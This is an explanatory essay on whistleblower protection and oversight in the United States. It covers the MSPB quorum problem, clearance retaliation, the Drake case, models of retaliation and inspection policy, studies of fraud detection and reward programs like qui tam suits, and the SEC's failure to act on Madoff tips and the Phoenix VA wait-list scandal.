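The MSPB has three seats and needs two members to decide a petition for review. It had fewer than two members from January 2017 to March 2022, and again from April 10 to October 27, 2025, after Harris left. Its administrative judges kept deciding cases in 2025, but employees and agencies that asked the members for review had to wait. About 1,037 cases were pending at headquarters at the end of September 2025.

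The Board now has two members, James Woodruff and Henry Kerner, so whenever one of them steps aside from a case, it loses its quorum and the administrative judge's decision stands by default. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40 percent of the petitions since October 2025. Kerner accounted for more than 100 of the recusals, nearly all in whistleblower retaliation cases. He steps aside from cases that OSC handled while he ran it as special counsel. Most whistleblowers have to go to OSC first, so they are the most likely to lose the Board's review.

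These reviews can change the outcome. In the part of fiscal year 2025 when it had a quorum, the Board ruled on 112 petitions in appeals that included reprisal claims. It reversed, vacated or sent back the judge's decision in 36 of them, almost a third. An MSPB spokesman told Bloomberg Law that many of the recusals came from the backlog and that the rate would be lower in normal times. That is plausible, but the recusals still affected employees whose cases were in the backlog.

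In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Woodruff as chairman and Charles Baldis, who had been running OSC day to day, as special counsel. The Board's third seat is still vacant, according to FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. The Board may also have fewer cases to decide. New rules would move several types of appeal to the Office of Personnel Management, the president's personnel agency, according to Wagner (2026), *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. In March the Board ruled that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. The full appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions has agreed to reconsider that ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

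Some people are trying to bypass the Board and go to court. Courts are slower and more expensive than the Board is supposed to be, but a president cannot dismiss their judges. Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's former pardon attorney, lost her job after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. She sued for reinstatement and called the MSPB "a dead end" (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*). Virginia Democrats have proposed letting whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. According to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026), the administration is considering much wider use of such agreements.

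### Security clearances

An agency can retaliate against employees who handle secrets by revoking their security clearances, which is easier to carry out and harder to challenge than other forms of retaliation. Because these employees need a clearance to do their work, the agency can then dismiss them for not having one. Losing the clearance also shuts them out of similar jobs at other agencies and at contractors.

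In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review the reasons for a clearance decision, including whether the agency revoked the clearance as punishment. The Board can check whether the job required a clearance and whether the agency followed its procedures. The Court reasoned that predicting who might betray a secret is a judgment for the executive branch, and that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess it. It thus treated the expertise gap, including its own lack of expertise, as a reason not to review these decisions.

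President Obama prohibited retaliation through security clearance decisions in 2012, and Congress put a similar rule into law in 2014. Intelligence employees can now complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the result. The agency's burden of proof is lighter than in the civil service. It only has to show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the employee's report, and the reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the threat to national security. The panel can recommend a remedy but cannot impose one, and the employee generally cannot go to court.

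In the inequality, C is higher and s is lower for an intelligence employee than for a civil servant. The chief financial officer's $600,000 settlement shows that employees whose clearances are suspended do not always lose, but the agency in that case chose to settle.

### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the NSA in 2001 and came to believe the agency was wasting more than a billion dollars on Trailblazer, a system for analyzing intercepted communications. He thought ThinThread, a cheaper program developed by the NSA's own staff, worked better and protected Americans' privacy. He also believed the warrantless surveillance program was illegal. He reported his concerns to his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. When three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about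 Trailblazer in 2002, Drake became an important witness.

The inspector general's report, which the department finished in 2004 and kept mostly secret, supported much of the criticism. Drake thought nothing had come of it and later began giving information to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. He has always said that none of the information was classified.

In November 2007 the FBI searched Drake's home while looking for the source of the *New York Times* story that had revealed the surveillance program. Drake was not that source, but in 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to probation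 and community service and criticized the government for making him wait so long. By then Drake had lost his career and his clearance and was working in an Apple store.

The government prosecuted Drake after he had contact with a reporter, so the case does not prove that it would have charged him for using official channels alone. But his lawyers argued that he had kept some of the documents for the inspector general's inquiry. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department and had improperly destroyed records that might have helped his defense. If Crane is right, Drake's cooperation with an official inquiry helped to expose him. An NSA employee who followed the case would probably have raised their estimate of r, whatever legal protections existed.

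### When a prompt response exposes the whistleblower

Drake's name could have reached prosecutors only through someone who knew it. But a manager can often work out who complained even if nobody reveals the name. If an investigator asks for a false invoice that only three people knew about, the manager has three suspects. An overseer that responds to every complaint will therefore expose some of the people who complained just by responding.

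*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with three parties. A principal, such as an inspector, wants to stop an agent, such as a manager, from misbehaving. A monitor, such as an employee, knows what the manager is doing and can send the inspector a message. The manager cannot see the message but can see whether the inspector intervenes, and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if the inspector does.

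If the inspector intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, a manager can threaten to retaliate against an employee who reports and never have to do it, because the employee stays silent and no investigation follows. The inspector receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, call this "silent corruption". The inspector can prevent it by sometimes investigating without a complaint and sometimes not investigating after one. An investigation is then weaker evidence that the employee complained. A manager who has made a threat must also carry it out after investigations that the employee did not cause, or the threat will stop being believable.

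In an example with invented numbers, a manager gains 100 from wrongdoing, loses 200 if an investigation catches it, and loses another 150 if he punishes the employee, because he loses a good worker and risks a lawsuit. She stays silent if he threatens her and complains otherwise. If he is honest, his payoff is 0. If he does wrong and threatens her, it is 100 minus 350 times the chance of an investigation without a complaint. If he does wrong but makes no threat, it is 100 minus 200 times the chance of an investigation after a complaint.

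| Inspector's policy | Chance of investigation after a complaint | Chance without a complaint | Wrongdoing with a threat | Wrongdoing without a threat | Manager's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond | 100% | 0% | 100 | −100 | Do wrong and threaten |
| Cautious start | 30% | 20% | 30 | 40 | Do wrong, make no threat |
| Full enforcement | 60% | 40% | −40 | −20 | Stay honest |

Under the policy that sounds toughest, the manager gets away with everything. The cautious start does not deter him from wrongdoing, but it makes threats not worthwhile, so complaints begin to arrive and the inspector learns how much wrongdoing there is. Doubling both chances of an investigation then makes wrongdoing unprofitable. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) recommends this order: "first get monitors to complain, then scale up enforcement", without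 making an investigation a stronger sign that someone complained.

The ratio between the chance of an investigation with a complaint and the chance without one determines how much an investigation reveals. Suppose the manager initially sees a 20 percent chance that the employee complained. If the inspector always responds, an investigation makes him certain. Under the other two policies, complaints make an investigation 1.5 times as likely, and his estimate rises only to about 27 percent. Random inspections without complaints would not work as well, because at a rate of 40 percent they would cost the manager 80 on average and leave him a profit of 20.

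The result depends on the manager having no other way to identify the complainant, which is doubtful if the complaint contains a detail that only one person knew. The manager must also believe the inspector's percentages, and the inspector must stick to them. That means ignoring 40 percent of complaints, some of them true, and investigating 40 percent of managers about whom nobody has complained. Few legislators would want to defend this after a disaster that an employee had warned about. It is also a poor policy for complaints about imminent danger, where waiting would do much more harm than exposing the complainant.

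Inspectors general can give employees who report wrongdoing some cover without ignoring any complaints. They already carry out audits that no complaint prompted, so a manager who sees auditors arrive cannot be sure why they came. An office that has lost staff and does only the audits Congress requires, on a schedule everyone knows, gives employees less of this protection. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) can provide hardly any, since it refers a matter to an agency only after somebody has made a disclosure.

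Severe penalties can also backfire when there are several possible complainants. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a boss who may abuse more than one employee. If the punishment is heavy compared with what he gains from abuse, a boss who has already abused one employee has a strong reason to leave the others alone. His victim then expects nobody to back her up and may keep quiet. Other employees may complain only because they expect their colleagues to. Reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common. One remedy they propose is to reduce the punishment, which would make each accusation easier to believe.

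## What insiders detect, and whether paying them helps

Some employees report wrongdoing despite the risk of retaliation, and researchers have compared what these employees uncover with what auditors and regulators uncover. The best evidence concerns private companies, because an exposed corporate fraud usually leaves a record in lawsuits, settlements and years of press coverage.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits settled for less than $3 million, and several other kinds that seemed weak or irrelevant. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. The companies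 settled before any verdict, so these are alleged frauds.

A search for news coverage returned about 800 articles per case, which the researchers used to work out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. For Enron they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the dates they had picked. They set aside the cases in which a company's own management or board revealed the problem, often after a financial crisis or a change of managers. In the other 152 cases, Dyck and colleagues found these shares:

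| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Employees exposed about as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined, although detecting fraud is not their job. But auditors, the SEC and industry regulators together exposed about 30 percent of the frauds, well above the employees' share. Employees seem to be an important addition to auditors and regulators rather than a replacement for them.

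Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information, which employees have and the SEC mostly lacks, made a potential detector about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements. With this weighting, journalists exposed almost a quarter of the frauds, presumably because a big scandal is worth months of investigation.

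These shares depend on many judgment calls. In a 2007 draft, the employees' share was 19 percent and the auditors' was 14 percent. The published figure for employees may be too low, because the researchers could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who got the credit.

Appointed monitors also did better later in the period. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. Congress gave corporate whistleblowers new legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had an effect, though with so few cases they could have missed a modest effect.

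*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a much larger survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers a different kind of fraud, in which employees steal from or cheat their own employer. It draws on 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. The median loss was $100,000 at companies with a hotline and $150,000 at those without one. Hotlines may not explain all of that gap, since fewer than a quarter of small firms have them and small firms differ from large ones in many other ways.

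The survey is probably a poor guide to how often employees report their superiors. A company wants to hear about a dishonest clerk who is losing it money, but in most of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the people who ran the company had a reason to keep the matter quiet. A legislature overseeing an agency is more likely to deal with leaders who have such a reason.

### Frauds that nobody finds

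Both studies contain only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden, so the studies cannot show how likely an employee is to expose any given fraud. Suppose 100 frauds become public, 17 of them through employees, and another 300 never do. Employees would then have exposed 17 percent of the known frauds but only about 4 percent of all frauds.

The comparison between employees and auditors could be wrong too, because the data omit frauds that were prevented or caught early. An auditor may make a company correct its accounts before publishing them, or a manager may stay honest because an audit is coming. Employees can also stop a fraud early by complaining to a supervisor. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can say nothing about these cases.

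### How whistleblowers get paid

The United States has two large programs that pay whistleblowers a share of the money their information recovers. Congress passed the older one, the False Claims Act, in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. The act lets a private person who knows of fraud against the government, such as an employee, supplier or customer, sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the proceeds. This is called a qui tam suit. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's damages, plus penalties.

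The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so at first only the court and the government know about it. The government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may carry on alone. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, depending partly on whether the government took over. For example, if a clinic overbilled the government by $2 million, triple damages would be $6 million, and the whistleblower would get between $900,000 and $1.8 million.

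If the government declines to join a qui tam suit, the whistleblower can still put the evidence before a judge. This right is unusual and valuable, and a federal employee whose disclosure the Office of Special Counsel has closed does not have it. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from TAF Coalition, a group that champions qui tam suits, reports $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments from cases the government had declined to join.

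Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, $5.3 billion came from qui tam cases filed that year or earlier, and $5.7 billion involved health care. The government has not received all of this money. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. This may explain why whistleblowers' awards, which Mondaq puts at over $330 million, were only about 6 percent of the qui tam total.

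Under the SEC's program, which Congress created in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, whistleblowers give information to the agency, which decides whether to use it. The program does not let them sue. To qualify for an award, they must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC asks them about the matter, with information from their own knowledge or analysis. The information must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

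The size of these awards varies greatly from year to year. The SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year, down from $255 million the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards more than doubled in 2026. An employee deciding whether to risk a career can't know whether there will be an award or how much it will be worth.

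### Whether rewards bring in better information

The False Claims Act covers only fraud against the government, which pays for a large part of American health care. Dyck and colleagues therefore expected rewards to matter more in health care than elsewhere, and they found that employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries. The difference remained when they controlled for other industry characteristics. But it rests on few cases, since the percentages imply that only about 15 to 20 of the 152 frauds were in health care and that employees exposed perhaps six to eight of them.

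*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses much more data and a design closer to an experiment. It covers more than 5,000 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions in those years raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but each applied only to the trial courts in that court's region. The researchers could therefore compare how suits changed in the affected courts with how they changed elsewhere over the same period.

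In the affected courts, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit and joined a slightly larger share of suits, and more suits ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, the department should have rejected more suits quickly. The rise in settlements is weaker evidence of quality, because the court decisions also increased the penalties and the whistleblowers' bargaining power, which might have led companies to settle cases they would once have fought. That would not explain why the department joined a larger share of suits.

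Rewards might also prevent fraud, which would leave no tips to count. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee looked for this effect with the F-score, which estimates from a company's financial statements how likely it is to have misstated its accounts. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger works, their study covers more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. Some had already faced state laws that reward whistleblowers for exposing fraud against state pension funds, while the others first faced whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank.

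Berger and Lee estimate that the whistleblower provision made fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely, depending on the method. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of rewards from that of the financial crisis, which hit both. But a lower F-score means only that a company's accounts look less suspicious, and some managers may have become better at making them look that way.

### What whistleblowers lose and receive

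Dyck and colleagues found that in 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82 percent said the company had fired them, forced them out or greatly changed their duties. Many told reporters some version of "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". The few who won qui tam suits received $46.7 million on average. But the 82 percent figure comes from only 17 employees, and the press is more likely to write about people who won a fortune or lost everything.

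Dey and colleagues tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers who had filed qui tam suits and compared them with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar job. Ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was still lower by up to $6,500, or 8.6 percent. They were no more likely to have gone bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average person found a new job within about a year, and slightly more than half of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

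The loss is probably larger than $6,500 for some whistleblowers. The researchers had no salary data, so they used the median income of each person's neighborhood. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but did not move would appear to have lost nothing. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary of their work, Dey and colleagues add that most of the cost fell on ordinary employees, while middle and senior managers lost little.

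A whistleblower who files a qui tam suit receives about $140,000 on average, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years and is far more than the expected loss that kept the engineer silent in the earlier example. But the average is misleading for a cautious person, because it combines a few very large awards with many suits that pay nothing.

### Weak claims, late reports and bypassed managers

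Rewards attract some people with nothing useful to report, as critics expect. Of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in the 2025 fiscal year, about 12,000 came from two people, according to the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower (2026). The agency can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. People who send thousands of tips are a nuisance but easy to recognize. Finding the good tips among the other 15,000 is harder and depends on how well the agency sorts them.

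A reward that grows with the fraud could also encourage people to wait. If a company cheats the government out of $1 million a year and a whistleblower will receive 20 percent of triple damages, each year of silence adds $600,000 to the award. The SEC tries to discourage waiting by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in 2025, though some of those whistleblowers may have waited out of fear rather than greed. It also considers who reported first when several people share an award, so waiting is risky if a colleague knows the same thing, but a lone witness with a steady job still has a reason to wait while the fraud grows.

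Companies worry most that employees will go straight to the government instead of letting managers fix the problem. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall. The SEC does not require whistleblowers to use the company's own reporting system, but it may increase the award for those who do. According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, companies opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent. Those figures surely make companies look worse than they are, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem had less reason to sue. But they suggest that many people who went to court had already reported the problem internally.

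### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, accusing them of exaggerating patients' diagnoses to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join the case. In 2024 a federal trial judge dismissed it, ruling that Zafirov was acting as an officer of the United States even though the president had not appointed her. No other court had struck down the qui tam provisions on constitutional grounds.

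On September 1, 2026, an appeals court reversed this decision. Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, wrote for the court that an officer must hold a continuing position. A qui tam whistleblower has a role in one case, is paid at most once, and cannot hand the role to a successor. The court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge: that whistleblowers use executive power the Constitution gives to the president alone, and that the president has too little control over them to ensure that they carry out the law properly.

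These arguments may have better prospects than the one that failed, since they resemble the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Three justices wrote in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits. But the Court declined to hear a case on the question in May 2026, six weeks before *Slaughter*. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes two more appeals that raise the issue, one that has gone to mediation and one awaiting a decision. The Trump administration has defended the act in court, so for now whistleblowers can keep suing.

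The best answer to the challengers is that the government can end a qui tam suit whenever it has a good reason. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran part of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials, and filed a suit that questioned the trials' scientific integrity. The government declined to join the case and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims were weak, that they conflicted with public-health policy and that litigating them would be a heavy burden. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, and wrote that "the claims remain the Government's to control."

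That control makes qui tam suits easier to defend under the Constitution but less useful against the government itself. If an administration does not want a fraud examined, because a favored contractor committed it or because the program matters politically, it can ask a judge to stop the suit and will usually succeed.

### Wrongs with no money to recover

Both programs pay a percentage of what the government collects, so an informant gets nothing if it collects nothing. In 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff, pointed out key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. This is the kind of help that an overseer without expertise needs. But the SEC had not collected any money in the case by then, so it paid nothing.

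Abuse of public power usually produces no money for the government to recover. A whistleblower paid thirty percent of the recovery would have received nothing for reporting the NSA's warrantless surveillance or the FBI's faulty surveillance applications. Thomas Drake's complaint about Trailblazer did involve money, but an agency can waste a fortune on a poor system without any contractor submitting a false bill, and then there is nobody to sue for fraud.

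Congress could instead offer a fixed payment, such as $100,000, for any report of serious abuse that an inspector general confirms. If the engineer in the earlier example thought she had a 40 percent chance of confirmation, the offer would be worth $40,000 to her. Added to the $12,000 she already placed on fixing the fault, that would slightly exceed her expected loss of $50,000. Awards in fraud cases are based on what a court or settlement determines the wrongdoer owes. For an abuse of power, however, an official would have to decide whether it happened and whether it was serious enough to pay for. If that official is an inspector general whom the president can dismiss, employees have the least reason to count on the money when their report would embarrass the president.

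## How an overseer without expertise judges a tip, and why warnings are neglected

Paying for confirmed reports would bring in more of them, and somebody would then have to work out which are true. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, of which 20 are both serious and true. One screener knows the field and forwards 90 percent of those 20 to investigators, along with 5 percent of the rest. Another doesn't know the field and forwards 60 percent of the real tips and 30 percent of the rest. With these invented rates, the results are:

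| | Expert screener | Inexpert screener |
|---|---|---|
| Real tips forwarded | 18 | 12 |
| Other tips forwarded | 49 | 294 |
| All tips forwarded | 67 | 306 |
| Share of forwarded tips that are real | 27% | 4% |
| Real tips discarded | 2 | 8 |

The expert's approval improves the odds that a tip is real by a factor of 18 (90 divided by 5), while the inexpert screener's approval improves them only by a factor of two. If investigators have time for 67 cases, the expert gives them 18 real ones. If they pick 67 at random from the other screener's 306, they can expect to find two or three. More tips would not help, because investigators would still have time for only 67 cases. A tip therefore narrows the expertise gap only if someone who receives it knows enough to assess it. Any office that screens disclosures before investigating them faces this problem, including the Office of Special Counsel,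 which applies a "substantial likelihood" test.

Poor screening can also make neglect look sensible. If an investigation costs $200,000 and 4 percent of the forwarded tips are real, investigating is worthwhile only if stopping a real wrong saves at least about $5 million. At 27 percent, about $750,000 is enough. The office with the inexpert screener will therefore drop many warnings that the other would pursue, even if nobody there is lazy or corrupt. But this doesn't justify neglecting a warning about an enormous loss, since even a tiny chance of stopping a $50 billion fraud is worth spending $200,000.

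### What Harry Markopolos told the SEC

Bernard Madoff was a prominent Wall Street trader who also managed money for clients. In December 2008 he confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC's chairman asked its inspector general, David Kotz, to find out why the agency had not believed earlier allegations. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. According to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 that raised doubts about Madoff's investment business. It carried out two investigations and three examinations related to that business and missed the fraud every time.

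The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who worked for a Boston investment firm until 2004 and competed in the same kind of trading. He sent versions to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. Madoff said he combined shares in large companies with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. That strategy's returns should roughly follow the market, but Madoff reported steady gains year after year. He also claimed to trade options in volumes that Markopolos considered unrealistic.

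Markopolos offered two explanations. He thought it unlikely that Madoff was front-running, which means trading for himself just ahead of his customers' orders. He called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely."

The complaint reached people who could have acted on it. In November 2005, Calamari and Dugan arranged by e-mail for the SEC's Boston office to hand the informant over to New York (*Madoff Investment Securities*, 2005). The case went to a staff attorney there, Simona Suh. In sworn testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), Suh said that she had never worked on a Ponzi scheme and had done few investigations of any kind. She did not know at the time what steps such a case required. She understood that the allegation was very serious, and one of her superiors remarked that a fraud of this size demanded attention. Because the SEC did not discard the tip, the outcome is more troubling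 than a simple failure of screening.

### What the investigators did not understand

SEC examiners in New York had looked at Madoff's firm only months earlier, and one of their managers told the investigators that the tip raised "basically some of the same issues we investigated." But the examiners had concentrated on front-running, which Markopolos thought an unlikely explanation, and had reasonably concluded that Madoff was not doing it. Suh knew that they had not focused on a Ponzi scheme, but not that the SEC had investigated an associate of Madoff's in 1992 on suspicion of running one.

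At the Senate Banking Committee's 2010 hearing on Kotz's findings, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, its chairman, Christopher Dodd, complained that supervisors had told their staff to look only for kinds of fraud they understood. This is a natural mistake for an overseer without expertise, because an unfamiliar complaint is easiest to handle once someone has turned it into a familiar question, and that question may have a reassuring answer.

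The investigators also misjudged Madoff's paperwork. Suh testified that they stopped worrying about false returns fairly early, when they learned that Madoff sent his clients statements and confirmations of individual trades. But someone who invents returns can also invent the trades behind them. The team still planned to verify the trades, but it spent most of its effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

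Suh doubted Markopolos mainly because he had no personal knowledge of the fraud. He had worked it out from the numbers, and she did not consider his warning signs to be evidence. Her concern was reasonable, since lawyers are trained to ask what a witness saw, but it undervalued a calculation that anyone with the right training could have checked. Markopolos had offered to come to New York, and his report named other people who might help. Suh asked her supervisor whether to contact them, and the supervisor said no. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, which quotes Kotz's findings, reports that another SEC official, a branch chief, took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not even pick up his file on Madoff, which was several inches thick.

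### The outside check that nobody finished

The experts whom Kotz hired considered one step more important than any other in a suspected Ponzi scheme, which is to confirm the trades with somebody other than the suspect. If Madoff had bought the shares, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds them, would have shown them in his account. Asking required no theory of options. SEC staff came close to such a check at least five times:

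| Inquiry | Outside source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Staff got the DTC records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004 examination, Washington | National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator | Examiners drafted a letter but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 examination, New York | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | It reported no activity in the period; nobody followed up |
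| Investigation begun in 2005 | NASD | It reported no options positions on the date in question; nobody followed up |
| Same investigation | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Staff drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

In two of these cases the SEC received a reply that should have prompted somebody to ask where the trades were. In the 2005 examination, the official who received the reply did not show it to the examiners. An outside check can replace a good deal of expertise, but someone must still recognize which answer contradicts the suspect's story.

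For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts repeated parts of the 2004 and 2005 examinations with independent data. They compared the shares and trades on clients' statements with Depository Trust Company positions and cleared trades, and concluded that a similar comparison at the time would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. They also found that neither examination team had the expertise to recognize signs of fraud, and that the SEC's examination office had no formal procedure for handling tips.

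### How far the case isolates the receiver's failure

Markopolos reported the fraud repeatedly. In 2008 he tried a different SEC official, and wrote in *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (Markopolos, 2009) that he had already submitted the material three times in Boston. He didn't work for Madoff, so Madoff could not fire him. Silence and retaliation explain many neglected wrongs, but they do not explain this one. Corruption doesn't seem to explain it either, since Kotz found no evidence that improper connections to the Madoff family had influenced the inquiries or that senior officials had interfered.

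Several private firms examined Madoff as a possible investment and decided against it because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed, though the firms had no power to demand records. They knew the business, and they stood to lose their own money if they misjudged him.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. Suh had been told that two of her colleagues were former traders, and both thought that Madoff's strategy was a common one. They knew from experience that the strategy was real, but the important question was how a common strategy could produce such uncommon returns. Madoff's reputation also mattered. Senator Richard Shelby complained at the hearing that Madoff, who had repeatedly misled the SEC, received more deference than the people who had spotted his fraud. Kotz told senators that many staff "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme," according to The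 Washington Times (2009). The SEC was also badly organized. Its Washington and New York offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one team about the other.

Being an outsider also counted against Markopolos. An employee who had typed up false trades would have had the personal knowledge Suh was looking for, even if the employee understood the scheme less well than Markopolos did.

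The SEC's failed inquiries also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the agency had examined him, and some found this reassuring. An overseer that investigates what it doesn't understand can leave the public worse informed than if it hadn't investigated.

The SEC's examination office agreed to all 37 of the experts' recommendations, including a requirement to verify a sample of trades with a third party. Kotz was also considering a rule that people experienced in a subject should review any tip on it before the SEC drops it. In the earlier example, the inexpert screener discards 694 tips. If the expert read those with the same accuracy as before, the expert would recover about seven of the eight true tips among them, along with 34 false ones. But the expert would then be reading more than two-thirds of all the tips, so the agency might as well have the expert read them all.

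### The waiting lists in Phoenix

In Phoenix, the warnings came from insiders. On October 24, 2013, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) received a hotline complaint from Samuel Foote, a doctor at the VA's Phoenix hospital system who later retired, alleging gross mismanagement and criminal misconduct (Griffin, 2014, *Scheduling Manipulation and Veteran Deaths in Phoenix*). Katherine Mitchell, who directed a clinic there for veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, was another main complainant. In February 2014, a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments.

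The VA Office of Inspector General expanded its work after a congressional hearing in April 2014. It published its first response, the *Interim Report*, on May 28, seven months after Foote's complaint. The final report followed in August. By then a team of doctors, auditors and criminal investigators had reviewed more than a million e-mails and the records of 3,409 patients.

The insiders were right about the waiting lists. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) counts about 1,400 veterans on the official primary care list in April 2014, and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Many were on unofficial lists, and senior managers knew such lists existed. Of 79 employees involved in scheduling, 28 described keeping or receiving printouts of patients' details, which could sit in a desk for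 weeks.

Staff also falsified the waiting times. The VA measured a wait from the date a patient wanted to be seen. If a veteran wanted to be seen on March 1 and the first opening was May 1, the true wait was two months. A scheduler who entered May 1 as the desired date recorded a wait of zero days. Thirty employees said they had entered wrong dates in this way. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

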